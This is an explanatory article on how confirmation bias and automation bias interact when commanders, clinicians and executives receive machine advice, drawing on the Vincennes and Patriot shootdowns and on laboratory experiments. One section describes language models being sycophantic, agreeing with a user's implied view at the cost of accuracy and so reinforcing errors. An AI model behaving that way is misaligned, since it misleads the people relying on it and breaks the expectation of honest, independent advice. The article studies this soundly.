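# How automation and AI interact with confirmation bias in leaders' decisions

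## What are confirmation bias and automation bias, and how can they combine?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The two can combine when a leader who already has an opinion receives a computer's analysis of the same question.

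Such analyses often come from a decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends options but leaves the decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how army cadets respond to advice, describes military systems that identify enemy forces, allocate supplies and generate courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff prepares for its commander. Executives can ask similar questions of a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Whether the answer corrects or reinforces a leader's mistake depends partly on the leader's prior belief, which is what he or she thought, and how confidently, before seeing the answer.

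### Seeking, interpreting and remembering

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) is the standard review of the older research. Nickerson's one-line definition covers only seeking and interpreting evidence, but he also reviews experiments on memory. He distinguishes the bias, which is mostly unwitting, from a trial lawyer's deliberate effort to build a one-sided case. The bias occurs even when people have no stake in the answer.

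Snyder and colleagues studied the search for evidence by asking participants to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Participants tended to ask questions to which a "yes" would look like strong support and a "no" would count for little. People often go along with the premise of a question, so the questions themselves could produce confirming answers. Darley and Gross studied interpretation by showing two groups the same videotape of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a well-off home rated her above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor one rated her below it. Pennington and Hastie found the effect in memory. Their mock jurors were more likely to remember a statement as trial evidence if it fitted the verdict they had chosen, even when nobody had presented it at the trial.

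One way to see what goes wrong in these cases is through the likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{p(D \mid H)}{p(D \mid \text{not } H)},$$

which is the probability of seeing some evidence $D$ if the hypothesis $H$ is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if $H$ is false. Evidence supports $H$ only so far as this ratio exceeds 1. Nickerson cites a run of studies in which people attended to the top of the fraction and ignored the bottom. Enemy trucks on a northern road fit the theory that an attack will come from the north, but if the same trucks deliver food there every week, they are almost no evidence at all.

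He suspects that the bias is especially common in complex and ambiguous situations, such as those in politics, because the facts can be interpreted in many ways. His main example from government is the historian Barbara Tuchman's account of the Vietnam War, in which officials who had adopted a policy put their effort into justifying it. This historical argument is much weaker evidence than the experiments. He also notes that the belief need not be false, since confirmation bias can lead people to hold a well-founded belief more strongly than the evidence justifies.

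### The 2-4-6 task and the positive test strategy

The best-known experiment in this field is in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each. After each set, he told them whether it fitted the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

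The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. These sets fit both rules, so the answer was always yes and the students didn't discover their mistake. Only six of the 29 gave the right rule at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. Students who were right the first time averaged eight sets before announcing a rule, while those who were wrong averaged fewer than four. After Wason told students their rule was incorrect, the next set they wrote still fitted that rule in more than half the cases.

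For years psychologists read this as people seeking to confirm what they believed. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of it was a "positive test strategy", in which people test a hypothesis by looking at cases where they expect the property of interest to appear. People who do this are not necessarily avoiding evidence against their hypothesis, because if it is wrong, the property may well be missing from a case where they expected it.

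Their argument rests on a small piece of probability. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that really have the property, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Then

$$\frac{\text{chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis}}{\text{chance that a negative test refutes it}} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If one case in ten has a property, checking a case predicted to have it is about nine times as likely to expose an error as checking a case predicted to lack it. Most things worth predicting are similarly rare. For example, an epidemiologist with a theory about who catches a rare disease will learn more by examining the people predicted to be at risk than by examining everyone else.

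The strategy misleads when the hypothesis sits wholly inside a broader truth, as Wason had arranged. The assumption about size then fails, and every positive test confirms the hypothesis. In Klayman and Ha's business example, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products, when in fact any visual medium would work. Each television campaign succeeds, and the company discovers its error only if it pays for a magazine advertisement that it expects to fail. If only prime-time television worked, the company would find out by running more television commercials. Similarly, a commander who believes the enemy is massing in the north and sends patrols only there will find the enemy even if it is massing along the whole front.

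Nickerson accepts most of this analysis but keeps the older label for typical behaviour in Wason's task. He says a positive test can refute a hypothesis, but people seldom choose one for that purpose. The difference matters little in practice for leaders, because in either case the danger is not knowing which situation they are in.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and sycophancy

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe users who don't watch the system or the task closely enough and, in severe cases, follow a recommendation despite contrary evidence. This leads to commission errors, in which users act on a system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. An omission error can occur, for example, when headquarters staff stop watching a road because they assume the software will raise an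 alarm.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject or discount algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as distinct rather than as two ends of one scale, because a person who does not over-trust a system need not distrust it either. The aim is calibration, which means that a person's confidence matches how often that person is right.

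Unlike ordinary sensors and alarms, language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user's stated or implied view even when this makes their answers less accurate. This tendency comes partly from how companies train the models. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, contrast it with an older problem with search engines. Someone worried about coffee searches for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and the engine returns a slanted selection of existing pages. A language model instead writes new text to suit the question. The user's one-sided search and the model's agreeable answer can then reinforce each other, much as Snyder's interviewers got the answers their questions encouraged.

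### Four combinations of output and belief

Suppose a commander expects an attack from the north, and a decision-support system gives either north or south as the likely direction. The system's output can agree or disagree with the commander's expectation, and it can be right or wrong, which makes four cases.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The output agrees** (system: north) | The attack comes from the north. Both biases lead to the correct answer, with a risk of too much certainty. | The attack comes from the south. Both biases lead to the wrong answer. |
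| **The output disagrees** (system: south) | The attack comes from the south. Confirmation bias leads to the wrong answer, automation bias to the correct one. | The attack comes from the north. Confirmation bias leads to the correct answer, automation bias to the wrong one. |

When the system correctly predicts an attack from the north, the troops are in the right place and nobody has reason to examine how the commander decided. The commander may still have become more certain than the evidence justified, and may trust the system more next time because of a case that didn't test it.

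The worst case is when the commander expects the enemy in the north and the system also places it there, but the enemy is in the south. Confirmation bias makes the assessment look sound because it fits the commander's expectation, and automation bias makes it look sound because a computer produced it. Neither bias gives the commander a reason to send a patrol south. A missing alert can also reinforce an expectation. If a commander expects a quiet night and the system raises no alert, the commander may make an omission error by failing to respond to a real threat.

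Now suppose the system correctly names the south. The commander is inclined to dismiss the output out of attachment to the northern theory, but also to accept it out of deference to the machine. Over-reliance on the system would, by luck, save the position. If the system wrongly names the south, deferring to it would do damage that the commander's stubbornness would prevent. Some people resolve this conflict by following the system only when it fits their beliefs, which researchers call selective adherence.

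An invented example shows how much weight an output deserves. Suppose the commander is 70% confident of the north, and expectations held with that confidence prove right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the system identifies the true direction 80% of the time, whichever it is, and that its errors are independent of the commander's. Over 100 such decisions, the output would agree with the commander and be right 56 times, agree and be wrong 6 times, disagree and be right 24 times, and disagree and be wrong 14 times. Agreement should therefore raise the commander's confidence in the north from 70% to about 90% (56 out of 62). Disagreement should lower it to about 37% (14 out of 38), making the south more likely. A commander whose confidence drops only to 60% after the system indicates south has adjusted in the right direction but given the output too little weight.

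A perfectly sycophantic system would always name the direction that the commander expects, so it would agree and be right 70 times, and agree and be wrong 30 times. Cases in which the system agrees with a mistaken commander would rise from 6 to 30, mainly because it would back the error on the 24 occasions when the original system would have corrected it. The likelihood ratio of its output is 1, so the commander's confidence should stay at 70%, but it would rise to 90% if he took the system to be independent. Batista and Griffiths stress that even an unbiased person who reasons perfectly well will make this mistake if he treats the system's agreement as independent evidence. Real systems fall between these extremes, and one that works from the same faulty intelligence reports as the commander will share some of his errors without being sycophantic.

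The biases can also act one after the other. Nickerson reviews evidence that people tend to give early information more weight than later information, and that they judge later information in light of the opinion they have already formed. A commander with no view of his own may adopt the system's first assessment through automation bias, then defend it against later reports through confirmation bias.

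### Why experiments must record the belief first

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 officers see a wrong assessment, "north", and 60 then choose the north. The system may have misled many of them, or 55 may have expected the north all along. Comparing them with a control group that receives no advice would show the average shift, but not whether the output matched what each officer already expected, so researchers could not place any individual officer in the table.

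Wason's task has a version of this problem. In 1962 Wetherick objected that an experimenter cannot tell from a set of numbers alone what the person who proposed it was trying to do. A student who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be trying to support "increasing by two" or to eliminate "even numbers", and the experimenter can tell which only by knowing the student's hypothesis at the time.

To deal with this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had participants classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile before receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst, then let them confirm or revise their answer. The researchers counted automation bias only when a participant switched to the AI's answer and that answer was wrong. They also limited the count to easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. That restriction matters because following a generally accurate adviser is not always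 a bias, even when the adviser is wrong. In the invented example above, a sensible commander who switches to the south whenever the system disagrees will be wrong in 14 of 38 cases.

The design can't detect an effect, though, when the two biases reinforce each other. If wrong advice agrees with a wrong first answer, nobody switches, so there is nothing to count. Researchers would need to measure confidence before and after the advice. Batista and Griffiths collected a confidence measure by having people state a hypothesis and rate its likelihood from 0 to 100 before a chatbot supplied the next set of numbers.

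Refusals are harder to interpret. A participant who rejects correct advice may distrust algorithms or feel sure of their first answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin concede that their measure of algorithm aversion cannot fully separate these explanations. Their human-analyst condition helps somewhat, since a person who resists a human adviser just as firmly is probably not reacting to the machine.

Nickerson concludes from the literature that people who have taken a position turn to defending it. An experiment that first makes participants commit to an answer could therefore cause some of the stubbornness it measures. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the opening question for a randomly chosen group and comparing the final answers.

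## What did accidents and experiments with earlier automation show?

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The plane was a civilian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and presents the data on screens. Aegis also recorded its data on the plane second by second. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Rear Admiral Fogarty (1988) could therefore compare that record with what the crew said they had seen.

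### What the Vincennes crew expected

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an assault over the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in the same waters in April, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. From 06:43 that morning (all times are GMT), Vincennes was also exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats.

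Recent experience supported the same conclusion. In the previous month American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But those figures are a poor guide to whether an unidentified plane leaving Bandar Abbas was military, because ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's air traffic centre in one week that July.

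### Seven minutes on board

Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew also checked its transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Military aircraft may answer in Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Throughout the flight, Aegis recorded only one code for the plane, Mode III 6760, the code the control tower had assigned to it.

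At about 06:50 the sailor responsible for identification announced a Mode II code, 1100, that he had read on a separate panel. The ship's intelligence linked this code to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the sailor had pointed the panel at the plane as it left the runway and then did not move it for almost 90 seconds. The panel kept receiving signals from the area around Bandar Abbas while the plane flew on, and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the plane's symbol on one of the large screens, so officers who looked up saw their own crew's guess alongside the radar data.

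The crew looked for other explanations. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the plane was late. Someone told Captain Will Rogers that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. He had planned to fire at 20 miles, but held off because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar.

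The crew also warned the plane repeatedly by radio and took its silence as a bad sign. But several warnings on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to reply. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the civilian emergency frequency. Silence was likely whether the plane was an airliner or an attacker, so it was weak evidence of an attack.

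Rogers received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed aircraft data to the others, began reporting that the plane was descending, when it was still climbing. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the plane at 13,500 feet.

| | Aegis record | What crew members reported or later recalled |
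|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III 6760 | Mode II 1100, taken to mean an F-14 |
| Altitude at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (the coordinator); 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
| Altitude at 10 miles | 12,950 feet, climbing | 10,000 feet and falling (the coordinator); 7,800 feet (another operator) |
| Speed just before firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

Much of the right-hand column comes from testimony given days later, and some of it may describe what happened after the missiles hit. One supervisor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet and six miles away. Fogarty found that it reached that altitude 33 seconds after impact, as it fell into the sea.

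The mistaken account also travelled up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its air corridor, when it had actually been climbing inside the corridor.

### "Scenario fulfillment"

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator was so sure he was watching an F-14 attack that he unconsciously distorted new data to fit. This is an extreme form of confirmation bias in interpreting evidence, because the coordinator's console displayed a rising number, whereas the viewers in Darley and Gross's experiment were judging a child's ambiguous performance.

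The coordinator's error spread because others trusted him. The captain's main adviser on air threats repeated the reports without checking his own console, and said afterwards that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Three other sailors supported the coordinator's belief that the plane was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached it independently.

Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the plane's distance, which really was falling, and listeners may have taken the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have confused the two readings on his console. Neither mistake requires a strong prior belief, and listeners couldn't check the altitude on the large screens because they didn't show it. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, preferred the psychological explanation. Crowe called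 the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake.

The two reviewers also disagreed about whether the final report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since the plane was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and he had under five minutes to decide. Crowe also thought that even removing the F-14 label would have changed little, because the crew would still have assumed the unidentified plane was hostile.

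The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, watched the same plane and judged it not to be a threat, and one of his crew took it for a flight carrying pilgrims. They had not spent the morning in a gun battle, which fits the idea that expectation shaped what Vincennes's crew saw. But the comparison is rough, because the plane was not heading straight for Sides, so its captain had less to fear from a mistake.

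### Which Aegis output was correct?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite Vincennes as a case of harm from algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita agree that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, but say more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

The investigation doesn't support the claim that Aegis identified Flight 655 as an airliner. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type, which people still had to judge. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe settings in which Aegis can label an aircraft as friend, unknown or hostile, but nothing in Fogarty's timeline shows the system classifying Flight 655 as civilian.

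Aegis got the transponder code and the altitude right, but the code did little to show whether the plane was an airliner or an F-14. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III codes and followed civilian routes, so an F-14 might have given a similar reply. The plane's steady climb was better evidence. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, although Crowe pointed out that a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

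Algorithm aversion also requires people to discount advice they have received, and there is little sign that Rogers did so. He was watching the gunboats on his display and relied on spoken reports about the plane. The tapes did not preserve what he and his air adviser had called up on their consoles, so it is unknown whether either man saw the correct altitude. No one in Fogarty's account says he distrusted Aegis.

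The case fits confirmation bias better. The crew expected a hostile aircraft. They accepted an incorrect Mode II reading that supported this expectation, and missed or misread the correct altitude reading that contradicted it. Both readings came from equipment on the same ship, so neither general trust in machines nor general distrust of them can explain the pattern.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

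Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, classifies the objects it tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system had classified one as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

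The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite, made automatic engagement the default. They add that in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and the person who had to decide whether to fire confirmed the wrong classification. These are commission errors, and it seems right to attribute them to automation bias, as is usually done.

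The operators' expectations may have contributed too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained for 12 years to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had decayed. An officer who has trained mostly for missile attacks may well expect the next alert to be a missile. If so, the system agreed with a mistaken operator in these cases, and neither bias gave him a reason to check. This is only a plausible reconstruction, because the board's public summary does not record what any operator believed before the classification appeared.

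That expectation was dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile classifications would then be wrong, even though it classified 99.99% of sorties correctly. The Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot's engagements were friendly fire, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

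The board also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that batteries were often cut off from information held by other units. It said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Either a better-informed operator or a working transponder system might have caught the error.

Accidents are a poor basis for estimating how common either bias is. Investigators study cases in which deferring to a machine or a colleague ended in deaths, and seldom the many in which it worked. They also know the outcome, which can make a warning look more obvious than it was at the time. The organisations involved also have their own interests. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis before Fogarty's findings became public, and the findings blamed the crew.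 The tapes support much of that conclusion, but they can't show what would have happened with a different display or in calmer conditions.

### Pilots who remembered missing warnings

Unlike accidents, experiments can compare how people perform with and without automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid responded correctly far less often than those who had only the instruments. The students without it did well, so the task was not too hard, and the aid probably caused the difference.

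The volunteers were not pilots, so the result might have reflected inexperience. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. During simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without an alert, which allowed omission errors, and in one event a message falsely reported an engine fire, which allowed a commission error. A real fire should produce other signs, so pilots could check the message against the other cockpit indicators.

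Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. After the false fire alert, for example, pilots recalled other indications of a fire that the simulator had never shown. Professional experience did not prevent these false memories and may even have contributed to them, because trained pilots know what should accompany an engine fire.

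Here the pilots got their belief from a machine and then falsely remembered evidence for it. The mock jurors in Pennington and Hastie's study similarly remembered evidence that fitted their verdict, but they had chosen the verdict themselves. A pilot who falsely recalls three signs of fire will think that the alert was well supported, and may trust the next one more. An investigator who relies on the pilot's account will make the same mistake, as Fogarty might have done in the Vincennes investigation without the tapes.

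The finding is limited because pilots gave these accounts after they had acted, so the false memories may have formed later and played no part in the decision. The memories may also have come from a wish to justify the decision, or from familiarity with how fires usually look. The pilots also had no view of their own about the engine at the start, so the experiment can show how people come to defend a belief they got from a machine, but not how they respond when a machine's output conflicts with what they already think.

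Experiments that stage a failure of the automation can show that pilots follow bad advice, but not how often following advice is a mistake. Collins, in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, relays a similar criticism that Lola Lopes made of a famous study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The study asked people whether certain consonants appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Most consonants are more common in first place, which is also what people tend to guess, but the study used only the eight that are more common in third. In ordinary flying, where the alerts are usually right, the habit of following them may save lives.

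Mosier later argued in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that high-technology settings require less intuition and more analysis. A pilot who cannot see the engine has to judge its state by whether the instrument readings are consistent with one another. This works when people read each instrument separately, but it fails when they make the readings consistent in their own minds, as the coordinator on Vincennes may have done when he mistook a climb for a dive.

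### First hypotheses among Army analysts and Patriot officers

The pilots were checking instruments, whereas a commander's staff has to weigh conflicting reports about an enemy. Laboratory studies of confirmation bias are even less like the staff's work. Many use fewer than ten pieces of evidence, all equally clear and reliable, while an intelligence analyst may have hundreds, some planted by the enemy.

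Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner tried to close this gap in *Expert Decision-Making in Evolving Situations* (1989). They gave pairs of Army tactical intelligence analysts an initial picture of a battlefield, asked where the enemy was likely to attack, and then gave them more reports. Analysts gave more weight to reports that supported their first hypothesis than to those that contradicted it. Their confidence also tended to grow, whichever hypothesis they had started with. That is hard to defend as good reasoning, because the same reports can't make two rival predictions both more likely unless they make a third less likely.

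Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues later studied Patriot officers, who have to decide within minutes whether an aircraft is hostile. They presented the same information in different orders and found that the order could affect an officer's judgment. The effect varied with the conditions and did not always favour the earliest information. An officer can therefore give too much weight to the latest information, as well as cling to a first impression. Both errors may have occurred on the Vincennes, where nobody withdrew an early report that the aircraft was an F-14 or checked a late report that it was descending.

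Some researchers, including the psychologist Gary Klein, think accounts of bias among intelligence analysts are exaggerated. An analyst who discounts a contradictory report may have good reason to suspect deception, and keeping a well-supported hypothesis is often sensible. This defense works less well for analysts who grew more confident while disagreeing with one another.

These studies also didn't test how people respond to automated advice when they already hold an opinion. Tolcott's analysts had beliefs of their own, but they got their evidence from ordinary intelligence reports, not a computer's recommendation. Mosier's pilots received automated advice but had no prior opinion for it to confirm or contradict.

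## Do people trust AI advice more when it agrees with them?

In later experiments, researchers asked people for a judgment, then showed them advice from a machine that matched or contradicted it. In most of these experiments, people followed advice more readily when it agreed with them, or felt surer after receiving it. This can be reasonable, because when a system gives an answer that a person already has good reason to believe, the match is some evidence that the system works. It is harder to tell whether people give agreement more weight than it deserves, and disagreement less.

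### Selective adherence in the Netherlands

The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on selective adherence, which means following algorithmic advice only when it fits one's beliefs. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the same teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment found no sign that people defer to advice just because it comes from a computer.

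In the second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the expert's, so people may be more likely to follow advice that fits a stereotype whether it comes from a computer or a person.

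The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and of biased algorithms. This is plausible, but both the timing and the participants had changed. Civil servants may have been more careful all along, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance. The design also relied on a widespread stereotype instead of asking participants what they believed, so we can't tell which of them were following their own opinions.

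*'Just like I thought'* reports that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their intuitive professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Officers who respond this way may catch a faulty system's mistakes, but a fair system will do little to correct their own.

### Clinicians who had already made a diagnosis

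Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental-health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess patients. Participants read a case and made a preliminary diagnosis. A mock AI system then gave its own assessment and a triage recommendation on how urgently the patient needed care and what kind. Participants found the recommendation more trustworthy, and said they were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when it differed from their own view.

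In this study, the researchers knew what each participant thought before the advice arrived. But participants only said what they would do about a patient described in writing. An expert's scepticism is also not necessarily a bias, because if an experienced psychologist's diagnoses are usually right, a system that disagrees with the psychologist is more likely to be wrong than one that disagrees with a student.

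Rosenbacke studied doctors who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), almost no doctor revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. Rosenbacke calls this "false confirmation". Even a perfectly rational doctor would keep the wrong diagnosis, because the AI's agreement gives no reason to reconsider. The commander whose system shares his mistaken expectation of a northern attack is in the same situation.

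Health Education England's guidance for the British health service, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, distinguishes between "confirmation bias", where clinicians accept AI output uncritically because it fits their intuition, and "rejection bias", where they dismiss contradicting output without proper thought. The distinction is useful because a clinician might carefully examine all the output that contradicts their intuition and still accept output that fits it without checking.

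### Using agreement to judge an unfamiliar system

People often don't have a record of how accurate a system has been. In three randomised experiments published in 2021, Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin studied how people decide how much to rely on a model without one. When participants had no information about the model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it had agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

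People can sensibly test a source by checking it against what they already know. A sales director who has seen the Spanish accounts can ask a new forecasting tool about Spain before trusting its forecasts for Portugal. But if she is confident and wrong about Spain, she will trust an accurate tool less and trust one that shares her mistake more.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a related finding that people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate AI whose errors followed a different pattern. The AI with the different error pattern would usually give a better second opinion because it is more likely to be right where the person is wrong.

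Outcomes are a better test of AI advice than agreement, but they can come late and have several causes. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 video-game players command a carrier group in a naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack, and another how many to use in defence. Because each decision affected the ones after it, a choice could cause a bad score minutes later. Players often blamed the wrong adviser, then changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample was small, but tracing a failure to the right adviser would probably be harder still in a headquarters that has many more advisers and waits weeks for results.

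### When is it rational to trust an agreeing source?

Suppose an executive is 80% sure that a rival will cut its prices, and that she is right 80% of the time when she is this sure. She asks a new system, which is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Its errors are independent of hers.

A good system will agree with her when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. A useless one will agree half the time. If the system agrees, the chance that it is good is therefore

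$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.50} \approx 0.60.$$

If it disagrees, the chance is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{disagrees}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.26}{0.5 \times 0.26 + 0.5 \times 0.50} \approx 0.34.$$

The same sums over 1,000 such cases also show what should happen to her belief about the rival.

| | System agrees | System disagrees |
|---|---|---|
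| Good system, her claim is true | 360 | 40 |
| Good system, her claim is false | 10 | 90 |
| Useless system, her claim is true | 200 | 200 |
| Useless system, her claim is false | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **620** | **380** |

The leader should trust the system more after it agrees with her. If her trust rose from 50% to 60% after an agreement, or fell to 34% after a disagreement, that would not show she was biased. Bashkirova and Krpan found greater trust in a system that agrees, but that alone is weak evidence of confirmation bias.

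But her belief about the rival should also change. Her claim is true in 560 of the 620 cases where the system agrees with her (about 90%), and in 240 of the 380 where it disagrees (about 63%). If she is still 80% confident after the system disagrees, she is biased, because she is treating the disagreement as evidence about the system but not about her rival.

A subtler mistake, in between, is to count the same disagreement twice. She might take the system's disagreement with her as a sign that it is probably useless, and then discount the disagreement because it came from a system she now thinks is probably useless. With the numbers above, she would end at about 70% instead of 63%. She is right to think the system less reliable because it disagreed with her, but the 63% already allows for the possibility that it is useless.

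The result also depends heavily on how confident she is at the start. If she were 99% sure, a disagreement should lower her confidence only to about 98%, and she should conclude that the system is probably useless, with about an 18% chance that it is good. This reasoning is correct if claims she holds with 99% confidence are true 99 times in 100, even though it looks like stubbornness from outside. If they are true only 80 times in 100, her mistake is that she was overconfident before she saw the system's answer, and she could weigh that answer flawlessly and still wrongly dismiss it. An experiment that measures only how far people move after advice will not detect this overconfidence.

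### Confidence after agreement and disagreement

In this example, the executive's confidence should rise by 10 points after agreement and fall by 17 after disagreement. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, found a very different pattern among 81 members of the public who used a mock symptom checker. Participants read a description of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI recommendation and answered again. The researchers wrote the recommendations beforehand and arranged for each participant to hear four that confirmed their first choice and four that contradicted it.

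Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% of those in which it agreed. That gap is weak evidence of confirmation bias, because someone who always followed the AI would also change their diagnosis only when it disagreed. The confidence ratings are more informative, since confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that a person equally sensitive to both would have lost about as much confidence as they gained.

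The small average fall in confidence combines two groups of trials. In the 148 trials where participants switched to the AI's diagnosis, they were slightly more confident (by 0.24 points) in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. In the other 176, they kept their own diagnosis and their confidence in it fell by 0.36 points.

The people who switched may have reasoned correctly. Suppose someone gives his preferred diagnosis a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, and the AI is right 70% of the time, with its errors split equally between the two wrong options. If the AI suggests one of the other diagnoses, the chance of that diagnosis rises to about 61%. He should switch, and he should be more confident in the new diagnosis than he was in his original one.

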